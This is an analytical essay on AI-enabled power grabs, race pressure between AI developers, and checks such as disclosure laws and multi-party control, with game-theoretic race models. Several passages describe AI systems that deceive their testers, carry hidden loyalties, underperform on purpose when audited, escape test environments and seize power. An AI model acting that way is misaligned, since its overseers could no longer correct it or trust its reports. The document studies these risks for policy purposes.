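# Checks on AI-enabled power grabs that may also reduce reckless racing between AI developers

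## Two dangers, and why the difficulty of alignment matters

In an AI-enabled power grab, one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence to take control that the law and other people would otherwise deny them. Researchers have proposed several checks, including requiring AI companies to disclose what their models can do, dividing control over the largest models, and limiting how a company uses models it has not released. A second danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Developers make this more likely when they cut safety work short for fear that a rival will get ahead. The checks on power grabs may also reduce this rush. If they do, governments and companies already have reason to adopt them, even though nobody yet knows how hard it is to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

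Either danger would most likely involve the models of a frontier developer, meaning a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, notes that by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. One reason there are so few frontier developers is the price of a training run, in which chips, often tens of thousands of them, adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its output scores well. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Copying the finished model costs very little by comparison, so one run can supply as many AI workers as the developer has chips to run them on. Companies usually use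 a new model for their own work months before they sell it. This use inside the company is called internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets the model.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue its intended aims and respect its intended limits. Developers cannot program those aims directly into a model, so they reward good behaviour in training and then test the result. A model can pass the tests while pursuing something else, and researchers call such a model deceptively misaligned.

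In the easy case, ordinary effort is enough to align very capable AI, while in the hard case it is not and haste is very dangerous. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how either could happen if models design their own successors. Models might be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they find none. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. The company counts this among the things it is least certain about. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. His warning is a reason to avoid haste with present methods, but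 it does not rule out the easy case, since ordinary work might still solve alignment if developers gave it time.

### When AI obeys the wrong people

If AI does what its holders want, it matters who holds it. The worry about AI-enabled power grabs starts from how people seize power without AI. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, so most side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have won before they have. A tenth of an army can prevail this way over the rest, who do not know that they agree with one another. Even then, the new rulers need other people to keep the country running. Davidson recalled a military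 government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread.

Sufficiently capable AI would weaken these restraints, because a ruler could replace the people who might refuse. Forethought names three risk factors.

One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose a country in a tense stand-off buys robots to replace soldiers, and its head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Forethought grants that such systems would face heavy scrutiny and that many people would press for obedience to the law. But a head of state has real authority to invoke, the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and the threat of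 war gives everyone a reason to hurry the review.

A model can also have a secret loyalty, meaning it has been trained to serve one person or group and to conceal this. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of a chief executive who replaces his staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models do the same to their successors, until the army deploys equipment that descends from them. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because researchers could train only crude deception into models and the work took a lot of technical labour. Automated research would supply that labour and remove the human witnesses. It is less clear whether auditors would find the loyalty, since detection methods will improve too. But even if hiding a loyalty is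 not inherently easier than finding one, auditors may miss it because they have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model's internals and training data.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, which means that only a few people can use a dangerous or decisive AI capability. In the illustration, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier development under one government agency, and keeps for himself a large AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides. He selectively takes opponents to court, stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, and uses it to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature without meaningful opposition and without needing a robot army. Access can also narrow inside a private company if executives give themselves unrestricted,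 unmonitored use of models that most employees are not allowed to use.

Each factor can produce the others. An executive with sole use of the best research models could give a model a secret loyalty that nobody else has the tools to find. That model could then underperform on purpose when outsiders test it, hiding its abilities and keeping them exclusive. All of this assumes AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published its scenarios, but exclusive access could arise sooner than the others because it requires only that a few people have much better AI than everybody else. Loyal workforces and secret loyalties threaten a state mainly once AI systems have replaced many of its soldiers and officials.

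### When a developer is in a hurry

If alignment is hard, the main danger requires no bad intent. Suppose a developer cannot tell whether its new model is aligned. Finding out would take months of testing, and fixing any problems could take longer. Meanwhile, a rival may take a permanent lead. That risk creates race pressure, the incentive to sacrifice safety for speed. Under that pressure, the developer shortens the tests, starts using the model, and learns too late that it cannot correct the model's behavior.

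An AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains how a model that writes research code could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that models inside the company had broken out of their test environment. A model that did this could then copy itself to servers its developer does not control.

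Automated research shortens the time available to catch such faults. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the loop behind recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. When a model takes over much of the coding and experimentation, the next model arrives sooner and does still more of the work. Each round leaves less time to check the newest model before it starts helping to build its successor.

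Developers say that competition constrains them. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious catch up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry on 12 September 2026 to improve its models more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the week before. Such statements are easy to make, and a company that wants to press on has every reason to point at its rivals, so they are better evidence that competitive pressure exists than that any company will resist it.

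Both dangers can arise whether alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary effort is enough, but a developer in a great enough hurry may skip even that. If it is hard, a power grab is still possible. Forethought points out that people might attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned systems, not knowing that they had failed to align them. The coup could work for a time, until the systems took power for themselves. Fewer plotters would use AI that was obviously misaligned, so the danger lies with systems that seem aligned. Plotters would also struggle to notice the misalignment, because secrecy shuts out the auditors and sceptical colleagues who might have caught it.

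Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment matter most when a remedy for one danger worsens the other, as merging all frontier development into a single project could. Forethought accepts that a merger could calm the race and allow more investment in safety, but warns that it would give one project a large advantage in capability and leave nobody outside able to check its models for secret loyalties. Someone convinced that alignment is hard might accept those risks, while someone convinced that it is easy would see a lot of new risk in exchange for safety work that was going to succeed anyway. They would not need to settle that disagreement to support a check that helped in either case.

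### AI in December 2026

Models now write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, the company estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, twice the share in March, though people were still central to the work. The fullest outside view of a laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D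 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit evaluator spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that its use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must rely on METR's judgement for much of this. The data included scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

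Some models are therefore stronger than any on sale, and a developer can have a hidden lead, which is the gap between the best model it uses internally and the best one outsiders know about. Forethought recommended versions of three families of measures to protect against coups, and each might also change how developers race. A transparency mandate is a legal duty to disclose specified facts about models and their use to the public, a regulator or an auditor. Multi-party control means that no single party can start, alter or use a training run or its model without the consent of others. Limits on internal use are rules about what people inside a company, including executives, may do with its models, with logs that reviewers can check for breaches.

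## The argument that one check can serve against both dangers

The case for adopting checks before anyone knows how hard alignment is rests on two further claims. The first is that secrecy and concentrated control make both dangers more likely, so a measure that reduces secrecy and spreads control should help whether alignment is easy or hard. The second is that the main drawback of such a measure is delay, which would be tolerable in either case. The argument fails if delay does serious harm when alignment is easy, or if a check on power grabs makes developers race harder.

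Many safeguards seem to work against both dangers. An audit for hidden aims in a model can find them whether a person put them there or they arose by accident in training. Security that stops an insider from tampering with a model also makes it harder for a misaligned model to pass its aims on to its successors. A record of what the company's chips are doing could expose an executive's private project or a model running copies of itself. Davidson told Filan that most measures help against both risks, and that the two aims conflict mainly over whether to merge frontier development into one project. He evidently also wrote a long reply in the online discussion of the Forethought report, going through the measures one at a time and reaching the same view, with some doubt about transparency.

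The same reply describes how one danger can lead to the other. A misaligned AI could divide and rule, offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence with each bargain. Rules against illegitimate power-seeking would make such bargains harder. Someone planning a takeover might also train a model to hide its loyalties and pass audits, and the model could then use those skills for its own aims.

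### What secrecy does in each case

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive job. He guessed that companies were then announcing new frontier capabilities three to nine months after achieving them, and he expected the first AGI to stay secret for longer. He thought its developers would fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash, spur rivals to move faster or lead the government to shut them down, and that automated research would let them continue with fewer people who could leak the secret. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared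 losing their funding.

A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and choose which worries to act on. Kokotajlo gives examples of the decisions they would face. A model that seems well behaved might be pretending. Retraining it so that people could follow its thoughts would take time and money and produce a weaker system, and it might not work. Those who approved the existing design would have a motive to believe it was sound. He thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believed was aligned. Some faults would lead a system to stop people from noticing and correcting them, and in a system more capable than its overseers, one such fault could be catastrophic.

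If Kokotajlo is wrong about that and alignment succeeds, the same few people will control obedient superhuman AI that hardly anyone else knows about, and they could use it to take over the US government. He does not assume that they are wicked; leaders who had made reckless decisions along the way might fear a trial if they gave up power, and might ask their AI how to avoid one. The public could not count on the president to stop them either. Kokotajlo expects developers to tell the White House about the project early, because a president who learned of it from a leak might shut it down, while one who had already approved it would see the leaker as a traitor.

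His remedy is to let many more people see what is going on. He once thought openness would intensify the race, but he now wants companies to report what their internal models can do and let outside researchers study them.

A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubted that publicity would spread power, arguing that power belongs to whoever chooses the finished system's aims. If the developers told the president, he would take over that choice. If they set up a public vote, the government could subvert it, and nobody has a reliable way to combine a whole population's wishes. This is good reason to doubt that openness alone would bring democratic control. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a plot is harder to carry out when legislators, soldiers and rival companies know what the plotters have. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group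 would still make the decisions, but he expects them to face better-informed critics, with 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower examining their safety claims.

Another commenter asked whether there would be much of a secret to keep, since outsiders can already guess which advances come next. Someone else in the discussion acknowledged that people in the industry and their investors may know roughly what is happening. But without a credible source, everyone else can dismiss it as hype.

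*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about states that race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It takes no position on how likely loss of control is. To win, a state would have to avoid a war with its rivals, then keep control of the system, and then survive the concentration of power at home. Even if the state solved alignment, AI strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power over their own country.

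### How a check could slow a race

A check on power grabs could also reduce reckless racing by slowing developers down, exposing them to observers who can object, or limiting what the winner gains.

Friction means that steps take longer. If a second party must approve a training run, or an auditor must examine a model before staff can use it, the developer loses days or weeks, whether alignment is easy or hard and whatever the developer believes about it. But friction doesn't reduce the incentive to hurry. A developer that loses three weeks to an audit might make up the time by dropping tests that no rule requires, so friction improves safety most when the extra time goes into safety work or when rivals face the same delay.

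Racers want power as well as revenue. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes companies and nations as competing for the power to decide who gets advanced AI and how they may use it, each confident that it would be the best one to hold that power. The long reply on the Forethought report argues that if the winner could use AI to take over, winning would bring personal supremacy and losing would mean complete domination by somebody else. A check that prevents any winner from taking over therefore reduces both the value of winning and the fear of losing.

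An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a decision. Suppose that skipping a month of tests raises a company's chance of finishing first by 5 percentage points, and that first place is worth 100 units more to the company than second. Skipping the tests then gains it 5 units on average. If the company expects 3 units of harm from the faults it would miss, it skips the tests. Once a check narrows the difference between first and second place to 40 units, the gain falls to 2 units and the company runs the tests.

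A smaller prize also reduces race pressure when alignment is easy. It may matter most then, because AI that disobeys its owner is a poor tool for a takeover. But a company convinced that alignment was easy might expect only 1 unit of harm, in which case it would skip the tests even for the smaller prize. Other prizes would also remain, since AI would still be worth a great deal of money, and *The Manhattan Trap* attributes the race between states to the hope of a decisive military advantage. A rule that stops a US president or a company's chief executive from seizing power in the United States does little to reduce the advantage the country could gain over China.

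Observation deters misconduct because a company can suffer for it once outsiders find out. A company that shortens its tests, for example, may lose customers, employees or permission to operate. If alignment is easy, observation discourages power grabs more than haste. Almost everyone would object to an order to make a model secretly loyal to the chief executive, however well the model behaved. Only people who think a model may be dangerous will object to a shorter test, and they will have less evidence of danger if alignment is easy.

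Governments may reason in the same way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, and finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if losing control of the technology would harm it enough. A government that thinks alignment is easy lacks this motive for restraint, but it could still want to prevent a power grab at home.

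Observation can also backfire. One commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* worried that disclosure would show other US companies which research to pursue and help them raise money. The person who replied questioned whether a company with a larger lead would use more of it for safety. Later in the exchange, a commenter listed further worries but still leaned towards thinking that transparency would increase spending on safety. That commenter put the chance that public pressure would reduce this spending at 2% to 20%.

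### A worked example

A check's overall effect depends on how these forces balance. In an example with invented numbers, the easy case has a probability of 0.6 and carries a 10% risk of a power grab, while the hard case has a probability of 0.4 and carries a 30% risk of loss of control. For simplicity, each case contains only one danger. Power grabs then contribute 0.6 × 10 = 6 percentage points of risk and loss of control contributes 0.4 × 30 = 12, for a total of 18.

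Suppose the risk of a power grab is 6% and the risk of loss of control is 12%. A measure cuts the first risk by 30% and also slows the race, which cuts the second by 20%. It removes 1.8 percentage points of the first risk and 2.4 of the second, or 4.2 in total. If the measure instead speeds up the race and raises the risk of loss of control by 10%, it removes 1.8 points and adds 1.2, for a net benefit of 0.6. A 15% increase would cancel the benefit, and a larger one would make the measure harmful.

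The table repeats the calculation for people with different beliefs about alignment.

| Probability of the easy case | Total risk without the measure | Change if the measure slows the race | Change if the measure speeds up the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 points | −5.1 | +1.2 |
| 0.6 | 18 points | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 14 points | −3.6 | −1.8 |

Everyone in the table can support a measure that slows the race. If a measure speeds up the race, the person who expects alignment to be hard should oppose it and the other two should still support it, so they have to settle their disagreement about alignment before they can agree on the measure.

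Real estimates are not much firmer than these. Davidson told Filan he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, which he called "very made up", and the chance of an AI takeover at about the same. He reached the first figure by imagining a couple of uncertain steps, each with a probability of around 40%. He then wondered whether it should be higher, since a coup could start in either a company or the government. If each danger carried 10 points of risk, the measure in the example would remove 5 points if it slowed the race and 2 if it sped it up.

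The example also counts the two disasters as equally bad, and not everyone does. One commenter on the Forethought report supposed that a human takeover was a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would prevent an AI takeover by ending the race, in which case it might be the best thing that could happen to humanity. If the example gave power grabs a tenth of the weight, a measure that sped up the race would prevent the equivalent of 0.18 points of risk while adding 1.2 points.

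Others in the discussion doubted that a human takeover would often prevent an AI takeover. Few people would be willing to help the plotter check the AI, so he would have to trust it. If the AI then handed power back to him, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. A successful coup would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. Someone else pointed out that the international race could continue after a coup, and that misaligned AI might leave the new ruler in place for as long as he was useful.

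### Whether delay is only a cost

If alignment is hard, delay gives researchers time to find and correct faults. If alignment is easy, delay makes people wait longer for the benefits of AI that would have been aligned anyway, but it can still help prevent a power grab. Legislators could use the time to decide whom military robots must obey. Auditors could obtain tools as good as the developer's, and other developers could build comparable models, so that no small group had exclusive access.

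If a rule makes a company wait before releasing a model but lets it use the model internally in the meantime, the company's executives have the model to themselves for longer. This increases the risk of a power grab, even though the rule looks cautious. A delay before internal use does not have this drawback.

A more serious worry is that somebody worse will use the delay to get ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts an argument by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid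 catastrophe, according to Semafor. Eight months later he was urging the whole industry to slow down. If alignment is easy and the greatest danger is a dictatorship with the best AI, a delay that affects only democracies could make a power grab more likely.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that such a race is already under way. It argues that only Washington so far appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, and that doing so could goad Beijing into joining one. The United States might then lose the race, provoke a war that could turn nuclear, or help create AI that escapes human control. Alibaba's plan is evidence of heavy Chinese investment, but a company's announcement is weak evidence of its government's strategy. The think tank was also objecting to a complete halt by one side. A two-week audit gives a rival much less time to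 catch up, so even someone who accepts the objection could think the audit worth the delay.

Delay could also hold back a developer that people trust. In the long reply on the Forethought report, the writer grants that someone who expected one particular company to win the race and solve alignment might see transparency as an obstacle, but thinks no company or project deserves that much trust.

### When fear of a rival speeds up the race

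Fear of a power grab has already helped to create competition in AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity was almost certainly not going to stop developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The two men later founded OpenAI with several others. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a later email in which co-founders told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one.

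In remarks from June 2025 that Windows Central reported, Kokotajlo said Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to work on safety. By his account, that plan collapsed when Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, who feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, set up OpenAI as a competitor. Some of OpenAI's people later left to form Anthropic, which added another competitor to the race.

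This is one case, and it rests largely on what the participants and a former OpenAI employee have said about motives. The founders had other reasons to start a company, and nobody can know whether Hassabis would have used his lead to work on safety. But the episode shows that people who fear a rival's power may respond by building a rival of their own. The same fear also led to an argument for shared control, in the email telling Musk that it would be a bad idea to give OpenAI a structure in which he could become a dictator when another structure would avoid that possibility.

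A commenter on the Forethought report raised this problem in general terms. The commenter wrote that in a just world, protections against AI-enabled coups would resemble protections against AI takeover, but that in a cynical one, leaders would install their own allies to supervise AI companies, and people who believed in the danger might speed up the race between the United States and China. The commenter offered this as something to consider and did not endorse it.

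Someone answered that such leaders would be staging a coup before anyone else could. Another reply argued that leaders would be safer joining with everyone else to make a coup impossible. Only one person or a small, tight group can win by staging a coup, so any given leader will probably lose, and allies who seem loyal can turn on each other. The original commenter agreed but doubted that leaders would see this, recalling that the United States and the Soviet Union kept supporting dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

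The long reply about the size of the prize suggests how to tell when fear will speed up a race. A warning makes people more afraid of a takeover without making one less possible, which gives them a reason to race. An effective check weakens that reason by making a takeover less possible. The check has to bind the rival they fear, and they have to be able to see that it does. A US company might relax if it could confirm that a US law restrained its American competitors, but that law wouldn't reassure it about a Chinese competitor.

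Warnings may still be necessary to get a check adopted. When Davidson presented the report, he suggested that the danger of AI-enabled coups might persuade people to slow AI development even if they saw no strong evidence of misalignment. People can understand why one person should not command an army of robots without a theory of how machines acquire aims. A commenter agreed that the public might grasp this danger more easily, but thought that opponents of a pause mostly doubted that AI would become powerful enough. That doubt is harder to maintain now that models do a growing share of the research at leading labs.

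Leaders who hear the warning might respond by racing. Davidson told Filan that in many settings he would rather talk about the rule of law, checks and balances, and "system integrity", meaning that a system does what its makers say it does and nobody has tampered with it. He said that talk of coups sounds extreme to many people and seems to accuse particular individuals. His preferred wording might also give leaders less reason to suspect one another of planning a takeover.

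## Race pressure, and what knowledge of rivals does to it

A law that makes AI companies disclose what their models can do informs their rivals as well as legislators and the public. A developer that learns a rival is close behind may cut its safety work to stay ahead, while one that learns it has a long lead may take more time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race and found, to their surprise, that the danger tends to increase as teams know more about capabilities, including their own.

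They describe this as an information hazard, Bostrom's (2011) term in *Information Hazards* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. The underlying idea is older. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with pointing out in 1960 that information can have negative value when people respond to one another's choices.

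### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' systems pose no danger.

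A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Even a company that likes its competitors has high enmity if second place is worth almost nothing.

Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ determines how much that point matters. If μ is 10, two teams differ in capability by 3.3 points on average, so cutting safety seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a team that abandons its precautions can overtake any rival that keeps them. A high μ resembles the easy case of alignment, in which safety takes little effort compared with everything else, and a low μ resembles the hard case.

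If the winner's safety level is s, a team gets s on average from winning and (1 − e)s from losing, so winning is worth es more to it. Race pressure is what a team gains by trimming its precautions, which equals es multiplied by the resulting increase in its chance of winning. Trimming also adds a risk of disaster in races the team would have won anyway. Teams keep trimming until the expected loss from that added risk equals the gain. They are then in a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

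All the teams would be better off if each raised its safety by the same amount, because every score would fall equally and the same team would win with less risk of disaster. But a team that did this alone would only become more likely to lose.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and his co-authors work out the equilibrium under three conditions.

With no information, teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, which increases its expected payoff by εes/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If this value exceeds 1, everyone chooses complete safety.

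With private information, each team knows only its own capability, x. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are less capable, and the probability of this is (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. A strong team takes more care because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a disaster. Balancing gains and losses as before gives es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/K, with K = en − e + 1, up to a maximum of 1. Under this rule the most capable team always wins, so a disaster becomes likely when even that team is weak.

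With public information, everyone knows the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. The runner-up would then get slightly less than s − Δ on average, compared with (1 − e)s if it accepted defeat. Overtaking is worse for the runner-up as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. When e is 0.5, the same lead allows a level of 0.6, and the chance is 40%.

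Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety, up to 1 | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/K | 1 − nμ/((n+1)K) if μ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n+1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ) |

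Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2. With no information, μ/(en) is 1, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk is 0. With private information, each team's safety is its capability divided by K, which is 2 here. The winner's capability averages two-thirds of the maximum, or 1.33, so its safety averages 0.67 and the risk is 0.33. With public information, the leader's advantage averages 0.67, but a lead of 1 already gives complete safety, so any further lead adds nothing. Average safety is therefore 0.58 and the risk is 0.42, the highest of the three cases.

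When e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk with no information is still 0. With private information, K is 1.5 and the winner's capability averages only 0.67, so its safety averages 0.44 and the risk is 0.56. With public information, the average lead is half what it was, but each point of lead now allows twice as much safety, so the risk remains 0.42, which is now lower than with private information.

Both e and μ changed between these examples. Two more combinations separate their effects.

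| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Neither low enmity nor a low μ is enough on its own for publicity to reduce the risk. By the same formulas, when two teams have an enmity of 1, publicity never reduces the risk and can raise it by up to 15 percentage points. When their enmity is 0.5, publicity reduces the risk by up to 15 points for any μ below about 1.67, and raises it by at most 7.5 points above that value.

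### What a disclosure law changes

The race model is safest when developers don't know even their own capabilities, but no law can restore that ignorance. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were in effect in this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A frontier developer in 2026 can test its newest model against its older ones and against everything its rivals sell. The only models it can't see are those its rivals keep for themselves. A law that reveals those models moves developers from private information towards public information, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns of the table.

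That comparison is encouraging if enmity is moderate. Publicity then adds a few points of risk when safety precautions slow a team only a little, and removes more when they slow it a lot, which is also when the risk is highest. If enmity is extreme, publicity brings no benefit in either case. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to guard their knowledge otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements.

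Enmity depends on what developers think the winner will do. Someone who fears that a rival will become a dictator, as OpenAI's founders did, may well have an enmity close to 1, while someone who expects only to lose customers has less. A check on power grabs should reduce the enmity that comes from such fears, and this can outweigh the risk added by making capabilities public. Suppose μ is 2 and enmity is 1, so the risk with private information is 0.33. If a law makes everyone's capabilities public and also halves enmity, the risk falls to 0.23. If the law lowers enmity only to about 0.76, the risk stays at 0.33.

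Sharing the winnings would reduce enmity too. Bova and his co-authors study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner donates a share τ, and developers consider the donations d times as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If d is 0.2, donating half the profits would cut enmity by 44%. They also find that developers who know one another's capabilities often have more reason to join, so publicizing capabilities could help developers reach an agreement even where it would otherwise intensify the race. But they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. The clause can therefore reduce reckless racing only if developers expect the winner to remain subject to the law.

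### When the stronger team can lose

The original model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. They consider two states, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety level. State i beats state j with probability

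exp(mkᵢ) / (exp(mkᵢ) + exp(mkⱼ)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the result is a coin toss. A performance advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the original one with two teams.

Publishing states' AI capabilities can either ease or intensify the race between them. If two states learn that one is far ahead, they compete less, because the weaker one cannot catch up by cutting safety and the stronger one does not need to respond. If they learn that they are nearly level, both may cut safety deeply, since a small advantage could decide the race. When capabilities are private, a weak state takes risks without knowing whether its rival is far ahead or just as weak.

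The benefit of revealing wide gaps outweighs the danger from close races when decisiveness is low, but when it is high, the danger can be greater and make publicity harmful. In a simulation with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information only below a decisiveness of about 6.

The reason is that when two states are exactly level, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut. Giving up 0.1 of safety gains about 25 percentage points when m is 10, but only 5 when m is 2. As m falls, states that know they are level restore most of their precautions. States that cannot see each other's position respond less, because they do not know whether the race is close. Luck also lets weak and careless states win more often, which adds to the danger, but under public information the extra caution outweighs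 this.

Even when decisiveness is high, publicity may add little risk. If the better performer always wins, Armstrong and his co-authors' formulas give a risk of about 49% at the simulation's settings, whether information is private or public. Emery-Xu and his co-authors print a general formula for the value of μ above which publicity is harmful in such a race, but it has a cube where the original model's formulas give a square. For an enmity of 0.5, the cube would put the boundary at 2.42 instead of 1.67, making publicity look helpful over a wider range than it is.

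Several of their other results hold regardless of what the states know. Greater enmity never makes a race safer. Risk also rises if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, partly because each state then gains less from its own caution, and partly because the loser is usually the weaker state and has taken more risks. Assuming that the loser can cause a disaster describes AI better than the original assumption that only the winner can, because a model can escape from a company in second place.

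A wide gap may not always calm a race either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, finds that a laggard will wait until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap increases the danger when the rivals are very hostile. A bitter enemy that learns it is far behind might gamble instead of giving up. Falling behind also encouraged people to take risks in the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

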